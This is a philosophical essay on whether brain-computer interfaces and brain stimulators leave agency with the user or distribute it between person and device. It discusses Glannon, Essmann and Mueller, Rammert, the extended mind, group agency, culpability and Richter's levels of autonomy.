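Using a BCI takes conscious effort, unlike DBS. A paralysed person needs to make this effort because she cannot leave a movement to routines that no longer reach her muscles, so what Glannon says about too much reflection in obsessive-compulsive disorder need not count against BCIs. *Reducing, restoring, or enhancing autonomy with neuromodulation techniques* (2015) distinguishes autonomous choice from executive autonomy. A BCI mainly helps people carry out their choices, while a stimulator for depression also affects how they choose. It is therefore easier to show that a BCI, which starts from the user's mental states, supplements them.

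Glannon's third technique is neurofeedback, in which people watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn to change it. He describes a study in which people with chronic pain learned to regulate the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain perception, and reported that their pain decreased. The learning takes conscious effort at first and becomes automatic later. Glannon thinks neurofeedback arguably gives people the most control of the three techniques, because there is no implant and they have to rely on their own skills.

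This ranking is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If an artificial system that connects in the right way is as good as a natural one, doing without an implant should not give a person more control. The best way to make the two claims consistent is to distinguish control of one's brain activity from control of one's actions. A man with a stimulator may have no control over the rhythms in his basal ganglia but still have complete control over whether he peels an orange. Neurofeedback gives people more control over their brain activity, but authorship requires control over actions.

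Glannon also says that the user of a BCI is "not the only agent in this process", because success depends partly on how well the trainer teaches. He counts the trainer as an agent, but not the interface. He also accepts that a user's autonomy can depend on someone else's skill and encouragement, and he says the same of neurofeedback.

### Extended embodiment

Glannon argues that users can come to experience stimulators and robotic arms as part of themselves, because a stimulator can become integrated into the patient's brain and mind. In *Ethical and social aspects of neural prosthetics* (2021), Glannon calls movements through a BCI "extended bodily actions" rather than disembodied ones. This supports the reply to Davidson that the robotic arm counts as part of the user's body.

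In the 2013 article, Glannon attributes part of this experience to feedback about touch and limb position, which he says users of implanted BCIs receive. The participants in Pittsburgh did not have this feedback. The 2021 review describes newer systems that provide better feedback, including one that partly restored touch to a man moving his own paralysed hand. How far a device becomes part of someone's body may therefore depend on which model they have.

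It also depends on whether the device is working. When a stimulator's battery runs down or a wire breaks, patients may become acutely aware of their illness and feel that they have lost control. A user who cannot get a robotic arm to move as he intends may come to see it as a foreign object that gets in his way. Glannon worries that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people who had high hopes of moving again.

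An action can be the user's own even if the device does not feel like part of her body. The woman who drank her coffee on Monday still drank it, even if the arm fails on Tuesday and no longer feels like part of her. People also act with equipment they never incorporate. A crane driver who lowers a load onto a parked car has done so whether or not the crane feels like part of him. Glannon comes close to conceding that authorship does not depend on embodiment when he says that the difference between neural prostheses and wheelchairs or everyday tools may be one of degree. Extended embodiment still describes something valuable about living with a device.

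Even a device that works well can remain noticeable. Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?* quotes a man with two sets of electrodes whose one slight complaint was that the batteries in his chest showed too much. This does not refute Glannon, who claims only that people are unaware of the electrodes when acting unreflectively. But seeing the batteries every day could regularly prompt the man to wonder how much of his good mood he owes to them.

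### From 2009 to 2021

Glannon was more cautious at first. *Stimulating brains, altering minds* weighed the physical benefits of DBS against the risk of changes in a patient's thought and personality. By 2014 he was arguing that the stimulator only seems to introduce a "third party" between the patient's brain and mind. He wrote that if the stimulation produces mental states that patients endorse as the real source of their actions, the actions are autonomous and the patients can be responsible for them.

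His book *Neural Prosthetics* (2021) applies the view to a wider range of devices, and in its *Epilogue* he sums up the present position as "no loss of control but shared control". The review of the same year reaches almost the same conclusion and considers some harder cases, including a memory prosthesis that uses electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories of events. In a trial with epilepsy patients, one such device improved memory for events by 37 per cent over baseline. Glannon argues that users need not regard the memories as alien, since a healthy hippocampus also works unconsciously. The device would store and retrieve memories, but users would still have to work out what the memories meant to them.

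He is less confident about interfaces that connect several brains. In an experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer decoded their decisions and sent them by magnetic pulses to the brain of a third person, who could not see the game and made the final decision. Glannon thinks that people in such a network may have less control over their actions than someone using a BCI alone.

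### Endorsing what the device has shaped

Sabine Müller and Henrik Walter argued in 2010 that neuromodulation requires some revision of the concept of autonomy, because it can influence autonomy's neural basis. Glannon replies that the disorders being treated have already damaged that basis, and that stimulating the right targets repairs it. He considers the effects beneficial, apart from some cases of brain haemorrhage and hypomania (abnormally high mood and energy). He concludes that philosophers should study how stimulation restores autonomy rather than revise the concept.

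This is a good reply for the Toronto patient, who wanted to be less depressed and became so. But the exceptions deserve more attention than Glannon gives them. A haemorrhage is a surgical accident, whereas hypomania can result from the stimulation itself, and it affects the judgement the patient is supposed to use to approve or reject his own mental states.

Glannon discusses a patient whose depression has lifted and who asks for a higher voltage to feel even better. Glannon holds that if the patient makes this decision with normal faculties and can foresee that he will become euphoric and irrational, his autonomy carries over from the decision to the euphoria. He is then responsible for his state, even though he is no longer autonomous by ordinary standards. This reasoning resembles the usual view of people who get drunk on purpose. However, it covers only effects that the patient could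 foresee and chose to risk, and in psychiatric treatment the doctor usually sets the voltage. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* asks whether the doctor or the patient should decide how happy the patient will be.

*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a case in which a device changes a woman's emotions without anyone choosing the change. She has a closed-loop stimulator, which records brain activity and adjusts its output automatically. At a dear friend's funeral, she realises that she is not really sad and has said something inappropriate. The device has registered her grief as worsening depression and counteracted it. Glannon's account applies easily to this version of the case. The woman's composure is not authentically hers because she does not identify with it.

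Suppose she notices nothing wrong. She reflects on her composure, decides that she has become a calmer person, and approves. If the stimulation lifted her mood while she was making this judgment, it shaped both her composure and her endorsement of it. Glannon holds that reflection and identification make mental states a person's own, so by his test the composure is hers. It seems wrong that a device could make its effects authentic by making the patient pleased with them.

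Glannon could reply that healthy people do not choose the brains they reflect with either. That is true, so nobody can demand that endorsement be free of all outside influence. But the reply does not help distinguish good influences from bad ones. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) warn in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* that hackers could influence the circuits underlying a patient's emotions and motives. If a hacker and a doctor chose the same setting, the patient might endorse the result equally either way.

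Glannon also cannot simply rely on what the patient endorsed before treatment. He acknowledges in the 2014 article that people who have been depressed for years may come to regard their symptoms as the core of who they are. He says that most still want to be rid of the symptoms, and the evidence supports this claim. Zuk, McGuire and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019), in *Alienation, Quality of Life, and DBS for Depression*, discuss a study in which nearly all participants believed that relief through DBS would be an unmitigated good. But those participants were imagining relief, and Zuk and colleagues also cite studies in which some patients who had the treatment felt alienated from themselves. When a patient's judgements before and after treatment conflict, we cannot decide which one counts by endorsement alone.

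Glannon breaks the tie by appealing to what a healthy individual "would persistently endorse over time". This excludes mania, and probably the muted grief as well, but the standard is now whether a healthier version of the patient would identify with her state of mind, rather than whether she does. Other people will have a large say in what that version is like. Endorsement is therefore not enough for authorship when a device shapes it. The patient must at least be able to withdraw it as well. She might, for example, reconsider at several levels of stimulation to see whether she still approves, although too little stimulation could bring back a depression that also distorts her judgement.

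Closed-loop devices make this harder. Glannon welcomes them because they respond to changes in the brain and should cause fewer adverse effects. But a device that adjusts itself gives the patient fewer occasions to notice and object. Goering, Klein and colleagues warn in *Staying in the Loop* that it may take the person "out of the loop" of control. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One suggested that patients would see a tremor as a mere dysfunction but mood as much closer to the core of their being. The researchers were imagining how patients would feel, but the distinction is plausible and explains why Glannon's account is more convincing for Parkinson's disease than for depression.

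### Whether "shared" means more than "assisted"

Engineers usually use "shared control" to mean that the user and the machine both issue commands, as in the blending rule that Farhadi and colleagues give. Glannon uses the term much more broadly. Many stimulators deliver constant pulses whatever the patient is doing, and a doctor changes the settings only at the next appointment. Such a device helps cause the patient's actions, but it doesn't monitor or correct anything. A closed-loop stimulator monitors and corrects activity in a neural circuit, but not the patient's actions.

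If a constant pulse is enough for shared control, then a pair of spectacles nearly meets the standard too. Glannon's own verbs, "enable", "compensate", "complement" and "supplement", all describe help, so "assisted control" would have been a more accurate name for most of what he defends. That name would also have made clear that the doctor who programs a stimulator often does share control of it in the ordinary sense.

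The change of name would not settle the dispute, because assistance can be a reason to see agency as shared. Goering, Brown and Klein compare neural devices to the caregivers and relatives who help disabled people act, and conclude that users and devices take part in a kind of co-agency. The comparison captures the user's dependence but fits the helper less well, because a caregiver, unlike a pulse generator, has her own plans and can refuse to help.

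Glannon's account works least well for software that helps choose the goal. He writes that the user of a prosthetic limb must indicate where it should go before it moves. A program that remembers the woman's habits may take the hand to cup A while her movements indicate cup B. The program has made a bad suggestion if she can turn the hand back, but it has replaced her choice of cup if she cannot, even though it compensated for her paralysis throughout. Essmann and Mueller object to the idea of compensation itself, which they think misdescribes what happens when a person and a device act together.

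## The case for distributed agency

Boris Essmann and Oliver Mueller accept that a BCI can restore lost abilities and that Glannon describes one way it does so. They object to the compensatory view behind his description, that the device leaves the source of the woman's intentions unchanged and only carries out part of a plan she directs.

Essmann and Mueller think both parts of this view are wrong. They argue that a BCI changes the brain that forms the intention, and that software that takes over part of an action may also take over part of directing it. They conclude that some interactions between people and machines are so intimate that it is hard to tell where the person's agency ends and the machine's begins. In such cases, they think agency is distributed across both.

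### A brain with a new output

The causal argument starts from a claim by Jonathan Wolpaw and Elizabeth Winter Wolpaw that the whole central nervous system produces ordinary action and keeps adapting to its surroundings. A BCI gives this system a new output and records it from one small site. The woman has to train a patch of cortex to produce a signal that can steer an arm, a job it used to share with the rest of the system. As she learns, the rest of the system adapts too, and this same system produces her beliefs, desires and intentions. Essmann and Mueller conclude that the BCI does more than supplement her mental states, because it affects what produces them. It also restructures the chain from intention to action rather than bridging a single gap.

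The premises are plausible, and the mutual adaptation of user and decoder illustrates them. But they are also true of learning the violin, which changes the brain and gives it a new output, and few people think that a violinist shares her agency with her violin.

Essmann and Mueller would answer that a violin stays outside the head, whereas an implant interacts with the origin of action. This is a good answer for a stimulator but less convincing for the electrodes in the Pittsburgh trials, which only recorded brain activity. The participants learned mainly by watching the arm go wrong and trying something else, much as a beginner on the violin learns by listening. People who use an EEG cap also have to train, even though nothing is implanted.

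Implants do have some direct effects on the brain, and Glannon anticipated this part of the criticism. He noted that implanted electrodes may reorganise the tissue around them, and that this could be beneficial if new connections grew to bypass the injury. But he did not think the change affected who acts.

A change in the system that produces intentions need not change the intentions. Months of practice may have taught the woman to aim ten degrees to the right of every cup, but she may still want coffee at the same times and for the same reasons. Showing that a BCI alters agency at its source would require evidence that it alters what people plan to do. Essmann and Mueller argue instead from how the nervous system works in general, and their conclusion is suitably cautious. They say that a BCI does not necessarily supplant the person's agency, but that the compensatory view can easily miss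 important effects.

They also borrow a distinction between motor, situational and rational control from research on the sense of agency. In the woman's case, motor control concerns the path of the hand, situational control concerns fitting the reach to what is on the table, and rational control concerns whether having a coffee makes sense, given that she hopes to sleep that night. She shares motor control with the machine. Whether she also shares the other two depends much more on what the software does than on how her cortex has adapted.

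### What people delegate to software

For the argument about software, Essmann and Mueller draw on the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln*, ask whether it makes sense to restrict the concept of action to the intended behaviour of conscious human beings. Their alternative is a graded concept of agency, which can apply to machines as well. In Essmann and Mueller's account of it, agency has three dimensions:

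- The intentional dimension is setting a goal and deliberating about how to reach it.
- The regulative dimension is monitoring and controlling the action as it goes along.
- The effective dimension is bringing about the change in the world.

A hammer contributes only to the effective dimension. People delegate this kind of work to save time, to get a better result, or to do something they could not do themselves. Essmann and Mueller argue that with advanced technology, delegation easily spreads from the effective dimension to the regulative and even the intentional one.

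Their example is a navigation system. If the woman's brother uses one when he drives to see her, he delegates the work of finding a route, which saves him time with a map. But the device also tracks traffic and reroutes him when a lorry overturns on the motorway, so it now regulates a journey that he would once have regulated himself by listening to the radio.

The effect on his goals is subtler. He had vaguely thought of taking the coast road and buying some crabs. The device offers the fastest route because its designers had a typical driver in mind, so he arrives on time but doesn't buy the crabs. Essmann and Mueller say that artefacts in general serve typical purposes rather than individual ones, so users adapt to the artefact's purpose more than it adapts to theirs. Another example they give is a search engine, which finds information and also ranks it by relevance.

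The brother has delegated some of the regulation, because the device detects and corrects departures from the route. The device also influenced his goals, but he did not delegate those, since he chose the destination and could have turned off for the coast at any junction. A device can influence a person's goals without having goals of its own, just as a restaurant menu influences what people want for dinner.

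### The flight to Tenerife

In his best-known example, from *Where the action is*, the sociologist Rammert (2008) asks who is really flying when an Airbus takes 240 tourists to Tenerife. The pilot depends on a co-pilot and air traffic controllers. The airline planned the route and departure time, and would not have done so without enough paying passengers. An autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the flight, and the automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening. Rammert concludes that the proper unit of action is the "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs, rather than the pilot or the aircraft.

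Essmann and Mueller apply this reasoning to a BCI. When a patient moves a prosthesis, the patient's activity is one contribution among many, including those of the surgeons and nurses, the engineers who built and maintain the device, the hospital, the funding agencies and the decoder.

Such lists show how many people and things a movement depends on, but not that all of them perform it. The flight would not leave without paying passengers, but a sleeping passenger is not flying the plane. "Flying the tourists to Tenerife" also covers several actions. The pilot lands an aircraft and the airline runs a service, and each can be the agent of its own action without being the agent of the other's. Rammert needs a way to tell which contributions are part of the action and which only make it possible.

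Rammert grades the contributors by three levels of agency. At the level of causality, agency means having effects, so a cash machine that hands over banknotes is equal to a bank clerk. At the level of contingency, it means being able to select among options and act differently when circumstances change. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, reports that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer use the navigation system as an example, because it calculates the possible routes and selects one. At the level of intentionality, people explain or control behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. Rammert says that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, though engineers can construct it as if it did.

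Agency in the causal sense is much weaker than agency as Glannon defines it, the capacity to form plans and carry them out. If agency only means having effects, then distributed agency is just shared causation, which nobody denies. Rammert sees this problem. He says that the vocabulary of agency yields no new insights for simple machines, and he limits his claim to advanced technologies whose operations are closely interwoven with human actions. Bruno Latour, by contrast, counts anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference as an actor. One of his examples is the automatic door closer, which replaced a porter and requires people to get through the door in a certain time. Schrape finds such indiscriminate attribution of agency only partly fruitful, and even that seems to overstate its value.

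The case for machine agency at the intentional level rests partly on a more modest view of human intention. Rammert suggests that only about five per cent of what people do involves reflected intentions, though it is hard to see how this could be measured. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also argue, in Schrape's summary, that human intentions are much less individual than people like to believe. People follow cultural scripts, and if culture can supply patterns that guide action, perhaps technology can do so too. Schrape replies that people also draw on experience from unrelated parts of their lives, as when John Boyd Dunlop, a veterinarian who had worked with rubber for years, developed the air-filled bicycle tyre.

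People can go beyond a script without being inventors. A waiter may recite the specials in the same words every night, but he will stop when a customer starts to choke. That people seldom reflect does not show that they can't, and on Glannon's account the capacity is what matters. Rammert would, sensibly, treat whether each machine has that capacity as an empirical question. *Doing Things with Words and Things* (Rammert, 2024) still describes highly self-active technologies as parts of "sociotechnical constellations" in which agency is distributed.

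### The robotic arm in three dimensions

In the effective dimension, the arm does the lifting. The woman's muscles contribute nothing, although her brain signals help to direct the motors.

In the regulative dimension, the Pittsburgh system divided control between machine and participant. Near the block, the machine controlled the hand's path and the participant controlled the grasp. On the compensatory view, as Essmann and Mueller describe it, the person retains both the overall goal and the regulation of the action. That is false of this system if "regulation" includes correcting the hand's path. A defender can still say that the person regulated what mattered, but then has to explain why control of the path over the last ten centimetres didn't matter.

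Designs differ most in the intentional dimension. In Pittsburgh, the participant delegated hardly any of it, since the arm almost always lifted the block that the participant meant. A program that favours the cup the woman usually drinks from has a larger part in selecting the goal. If it moves the hand to that cup when she wants the other, it has determined, without deliberating, a goal that deliberation should have determined.

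The arm can also gradually change what the woman intends to do. It can help only with objects that the camera recognises and for which somebody has programmed a grasp. After a year, she may prefer the mug with the big handle and may have stopped thinking about scratching her ear. This doesn't show that the arm has intentions of its own, however, because high shelves have a similar effect on short people, and shelves have no intentions.

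Rammert's scale for technical objects helps distinguish these designs. An arm that only executes the decoder's commands is at most semi-active, like a machine tool. If the camera corrects its path, the arm is re-active, like a heating system that adjusts to the temperature. If it infers a goal and begins to help unasked, it is pro-active, like the stability control in a car. Rammert thinks the language of agency starts to be useful at about this point. A program of this kind provided most of the assistance the Pittsburgh participants received, so he could reasonably apply that language to it. But car stability control is also in this category, and few drivers who avoid an accident with its help believe they shared the achievement with another agent.

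### Hybrid agency and its price

Essmann and Mueller call agency "hybrid" when it is distributed across a person and a neurotechnological device. This special case of distributed agency requires a direct connection to the brain, so the woman and her arm qualify but the brother and his navigation system do not. Hybrid agency also includes the exchanges among the machines, which Rammert calls "intra-activity". The decoder sends the blending program a velocity, the camera sends it the position of the cup, and the woman sees only the result.

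The concept has a partly ethical purpose. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which assesses people's lives by their real opportunities to be and do things that contribute to their well-being. Essmann and Mueller call the opportunities that arise from hybrid agency "cyberbilities". If a paralysed woman learns to steer a wheelchair with a BCI, the cyberbility is the opportunity this skill gives her, such as going to a wedding and seeing her friends, rather than the skill itself.

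Essmann and Mueller want users to be able to identify with what they do through the device. A user might say that she acted with the technology's support, that she and the device acted together, or that she acted and noticed no interference. Essmann and Mueller regard all three as good signs. They may be right, but only "the device and I acted together" names two agents. The other two descriptions are fully compatible with Glannon's view. Hybrid agency seems better developed as a way of assessing how devices affect people's lives than as an account of who the agent is.

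Essmann and Mueller raise an objection to their own approach. If well-being is the goal, that might justify replacing "natural" agency with a technological kind that is in some way deficient. A machine might even come to know better than its user which kind would make her better off, and decide for her.

Essmann and Mueller admit that there is probably no clear answer, but they make two points in reply. First, natural agency is hard to define. Social and political institutions already influence which intentions people can form, and technology has long affected how people act. Second, trade-offs can be acceptable. A user whose prosthesis controls much of each grasp and whose wheelchair navigates to work by itself could become self-sufficient at home and earn a living, but she would lose some control over her movements and some of the planning. They think this may be acceptable if the devices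 generally perform in line with her intentions. It might become unacceptable if a device severely influenced her decisions or how she forms intentions. How much influence is acceptable is an ethical, legal and political question that engineers can't settle by measurement.

This answer is humane, but it fits awkwardly with the claim that agency belongs to the hybrid. If the woman and the wheelchair together were the agent, moving the route planning from her to the chair would be no more of a loss than moving a task between departments of a company. Essmann and Mueller call it a loss because she no longer does the planning. They could reply that agency is distributed while moral concern belongs to the person, which is a coherent position. But then we would have to look at the person's own share of agency, rather than the fact that it is distributed, to know what to protect.

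### How much of this Glannon already accepts

Essmann and Mueller criticise the compensatory view for treating agency as a purely biological function and overlooking the social side of using a device. This criticism is not quite fair to Glannon, who writes that restoring agency involves neurophysiological, psychological and social factors. He also counts the trainer as a second agent and holds that agency and autonomy lie on a continuum.

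These concessions support distributed agency less than they seem to. The trainer is a human being with her own plans, so Glannon can count her as an agent without counting the decoder as one. His degrees of agency also describe one person's capacities, not shares of a total. When depression reduces what a man can bring himself to do, nobody else gains the agency he loses. Essmann and Mueller need agency to be something that several contributors can hold parts of at once, and Glannon's continuum does not show that it is.

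They accept the compensatory view's claim that BCIs can compensate for lost abilities, but object that describing them this way obscures other effects. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether a machine that regulates an action participates in the agency, and what happens when a machine helps to set the goal. This is narrower than the question of whether there is one agent or many. Glannon says little about goal-setting.

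The sociologists Kropp and Renner (2026) go further than either side. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* describes agency as an emergent, relational property of configurations of humans and machines. On its account of "co-agency", both people and machines act in ways that are purposively intended and in ways that are determined. It is easy to accept that agency arises in relationships, but it does not follow that the relationship itself acts. A conversation needs two people, but each still speaks her own sentences. The claim that machines act with purpose would matter if true, but it needs support from facts about particular machines.

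### The extended mind

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions without starting from brain implants. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skin. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

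The argument depends on the premise that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking were it to happen in the head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere. Otto must also have the notebook reliably at hand, find it easy to consult and trust it without checking. The woman's grasping program does much of what her motor routines did before her injury, so by this reasoning it may be part of her equipment for acting. An arm that stays mounted on her wheelchair is a better candidate than one she uses only once a week in a laboratory. Critics object that something can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it.

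Even if the argument succeeds, it yields an extended person rather than a joint agent. Otto remembers the address, and nobody says that he and the notebook remember it together. Clark and Chalmers suggest that Otto himself extends to include the notebook. Applied to the arm, the argument supports Glannon's extended embodiment at least as well as it supports hybrid agency, because it makes the program part of the woman rather than a second party with which she shares control.

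Writers who apply these ideas to BCIs tend to give the user the central role. Heersmink (2008), in *Ghost in the Machine*, argues that BCIs for spelling words or moving around a virtual environment form "hybrid cognitive systems" with their users. But he also says that all BCIs extend the means by which users realise their intentions, which leaves the intentions with the users. *From Neural Signal to Embodied Action* combines shared agency, as "co-negotiation" between human and machine, with preserving the user's "cognitive sovereignty". It is hard to have both when the negotiation fails. If the farmer tries to say "goat" and the language model makes it "coat", he is sovereign only if he can overrule the device.

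### Group agency

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. A group qualifies if it has something like beliefs and goals, if it can act on them, and if these attitudes are more than a tally of its members' attitudes.

Suppose a hospital committee will lend a patient a robotic arm if and only if she would benefit from it and can learn to use it.

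| | Would she benefit? | Can she learn? | Lend the arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers break the rule. The committee could be consistent as a group by voting only on the two conditions and accepting what follows. It would then lend the arm, although two of its three members think it should not. The decision is the committee's, and it cannot be inferred from what most of the members would do.

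The premise that an organised whole can have attitudes of its own and keep them in order does lead to a system that acts, but it is unclear whether the woman and her arm satisfy it. Suppose she steers towards the right-hand cup with velocity (8, −6) while the machine steers towards the left-hand one with velocity (8, 6), and each has a weight of 0.5. The blended velocity is (8, 0), which takes the hand straight into the gap between the cups, where neither was heading. The system has no goal that reaching the gap would serve, although the movement may look like a decision of the whole system. A committee in this position could notice that the move was pointless and reconsider, whereas the blending rule simply sends the command to the motors.

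An engineer could improve the system by making it detect the conflict and stop until she indicates which cup she wants. Muelling and colleagues' rule, which gives the user more weight when the two commands differ greatly, is a step toward this. But the more reliably the system defers to her, the less reason there is to credit it with attitudes of its own, just as a committee that always does what its chair wants has no policy except the chair's. The woman and her arm would be a more convincing group agent if the system could sometimes overrule her to pursue a goal that it maintained. Few users would ask for that feature, though many might want the system to refuse a command that would spill boiling coffee on them.

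### Intentions that form along the way

Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo write about generative systems, programs that produce text, images or other material in response to what a person has done so far. Someone writing with one may begin a sentence without knowing how it will end. The program suggests a continuation, she accepts it, changes it or writes something else, and the program then suggests more. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this "midtended" cognition, because it falls between intending something from within and extending one's mind with an outside resource. Unlike Otto's notebook, which gives him back what he wrote in it, a generative program offers material the user never wrote while she is still working out what she means.

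The argument for distributed agency depends on the premise that an intention can take shape during an action instead of being complete before it starts. If so, the machine's contribution partway through the action can become part of the intention, rather than an outside cause of the plan or a means of carrying it out.

In the goat example, the farmer knew which word he wanted and the device got it wrong. A better illustration is a message to his daughter that he starts with "I wanted to tell you that I" before hesitating. The device offers "am proud of you". He had been going to say something about the tractor, or perhaps nothing very definite, but he sees that the words are true and sends them. He, rather than the device, seems to have told his daughter he was proud of her, but the device did more than help him express an intention he already had.

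On this account, the person still acts. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo treat the program's interventions as part of the human agent's own creative process. But the person's intention now comes from both the person and the program. A friend who finishes one's sentences can have the same effect, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think working with generative systems is closer to social interaction than to using a notebook. The program, though, can intervene more often than a friend and at a finer level of detail, before the user has a plan she could state.

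Of these arguments, this one bears most on the intentional dimension and poses the greatest problem for the standard view of agency. It could apply to movement as well as words. Suppose the woman looks over the table, vaguely wanting something, and the arm, updating its estimate many times a second, drifts towards the biscuits. She notices, thinks a biscuit would be nice and steers the hand the rest of the way. On the standard view, the reach is her action if her intention caused it in the right way. But an intention she formed halfway through the reach cannot have caused the first half.

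## The case that only the person acts

Defenders of the standard view can answer that the woman performed only the second part of the reach for the biscuits, and that nobody performed the first. Until she noticed where the hand was going, it was only drifting, as a bicycle may start to roll downhill while its rider is looking at a map. Once she noticed and began to steer, she was reaching for a biscuit. An advocate of distributed agency will reply that a slope does not respond to where the rider wants to go, whereas the arm's program was estimating what the woman wanted. That difference is real, and anyone who thinks that only the person acts has to explain why it does not make the program an agent.

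### Judging someone who used a machine

Suppose the arm tips hot coffee over a visitor. In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, Rathkopf (2024) argues that it is confused to require that we find out whether the decoder read the woman's intention correctly before we decide whether she is culpable. He also argues that we should treat action through a BCI like action with an ordinary, though complex, tool, at least when we judge moral culpability.

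A comparison with driving makes this plausible. When a car hits a cyclist, we judge the driver by what she was trying to do, what she knew about the brakes and whether she was careful. We can judge the woman using the arm the same way, and the decoder's accuracy does not always settle whether she is to blame. If the arm has been jerking to the left all morning and she moves a full cup over a sleeping baby, she is reckless, even if her intention is harmless and the decoder then misreads it. If she means to hand the visitor a cup and the decoder reads every movement perfectly, she is blameless when the handle comes off because of a crack nobody could see.

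The idea of decoding an intention correctly is also often unclear. The Pittsburgh decoder estimated four velocities but not the plan behind the movement, so it could get all four right whether the participant meant to pour coffee into a mug or onto someone.

Decoding errors still matter as evidence. If the woman says she meant to put the cup down but the arm threw it, a recording of the decoder's mistake would support her. The recording helps show what she intended, as skid marks help show what a driver did, but her culpability depends on what she intended and how careful she was.

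An advocate of distributed agency can accept all of this and still deny that it settles who acted. Rathkopf limits his claim to culpability, and something can act without being culpable, like a cat that knocks a cup off a table. The advocate can add that a car handles much the same from day to day, whereas a decoder may change and its user adapts to it. This limits what the woman can foresee, and so what we can blame her for, but it doesn't add a second agent. Someone driving a borrowed car is still the driver, even though she also has less idea of how it will handle.

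### Coupling and its limits

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who criticise the extended mind, argue that being causally coupled to a process does not make something part of it. If a baker kneads dough in time to music on the radio, the music affects every push, but the radio is not kneading. By the same reasoning, the woman and the decoder may affect each other many times a second while she alone does the reaching. Anyone who thinks the decoder shares in the reaching needs a further premise about what makes a contribution part of an action.

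Adams and Aizawa also object to what they call cognitive bloat. As Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich explain in *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, the objection is that the extended mind theory cannot distinguish things that help to constitute thinking from mere tools for thinking, and so extends the mind so far that the concept becomes useless. Agency can be extended in the same way, for example when the passengers and the airline's planners count as part of what flies an aircraft to Tenerife.

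Advocates of distributed agency have a good reply to this charge. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed criteria for telling tools from extensions of the mind, and later writers developed them into several dimensions for judging how closely a device is integrated with its user. Advocates could similarly count only contributions that are reliably available, fitted to the particular user and involved in correcting the movement as it happens. The decoder and the grasping program might then qualify, while the hospital's funding agency would not.

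However, the same criteria also describe the woman's cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to correct her movements. It is always available, fits nobody else and works without her noticing, but nobody says that she and her cerebellum share agency. As a device becomes more tightly integrated with her, it becomes less like a tool and easier to treat as part of her. To be a partner, it would need something else, such as goals of its own.

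The coupling objection also weakens the case made by Glannon's side. If being connected to the woman's brain does not make the robotic arm part of her, extended embodiment is a weaker answer to Davidson's claim that people only ever move their bodies, and dropping that claim would be safer.

Heinrichs and colleagues describe a similar worry in ethics, where treating external aids to thinking as morally important might seem to imply that they all matter in the same way. The reply is that they can all matter but in different ways, for instance because only some require surgery. One can therefore care a great deal about what a decoder does to the woman without regarding it as a fellow agent.

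### What a machine cannot answer for

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, offers a reason for treating people and devices differently that does not depend on how closely they are connected. He takes three levels of autonomy from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. His use of the word is broader than Glannon's, since it covers a system's freedom to select means or goals as well as a person's capacity to reflect on her motives. The levels apply to the woman and her arm as follows:

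| Level | What it involves | Example at the table | Can people delegate the responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Selecting the means to a given end | The path of the hand | Almost completely, within limits |
| Strategic | Selecting or ranking ends within a wider set of goals | Which cup to fetch first | Partly, if people can intervene and stop the process |
| Moral | Recognising a principle as one's reason for acting | Leaving her brother's cup alone because it is his | No |

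Richter argues that machines can reach only the operational and strategic levels because they have dispositions but are not answerable to norms. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. Richter thinks statements about dispositions can describe everything a device does, however complicated the device is and whether its behaviour was learned or programmed. Such statements concern what can, must or would happen, which philosophers call alethic modality.

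Commitment, entitlement and responsibility belong to another vocabulary, which philosophers call deontic. Following Robert Brandom, Richter holds that this vocabulary cannot be reduced to talk of dispositions. Suppose the woman has promised a visitor the blue cup and then gives it to her brother. Even if she is disposed to break most of her promises and everyone at the table expected her to break this one, she still owed the visitor the cup, and the visitor can complain. If the arm fetches the white cup when its program's settings call for the blue one, the program has malfunctioned. An engineer will correct it, and nobody will think that it has let the visitor down.

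A program that was supposed to fetch the blue cup and doesn't has also failed to meet a standard, but people set that standard, and the program does not hold itself to it. Richter thinks that moral autonomy exists only between beings who recognise each other as autonomous. In his view, no list of properties can establish it, and nobody can infer it from another person's behaviour, because a kind act may have a selfish motive.

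This makes Richter's position hard to refute, but also hard to defend against someone who thinks that machines might one day qualify. A machine would qualify only if we recognised it and it recognised us in return. Whether it could do so seems to depend on its abilities, yet Richter has ruled out settling the matter by abilities. The problem does not arise in practice for today's decoders and grasping programs, because they do not make promises, accept complaints or ask anything of the people who use them.

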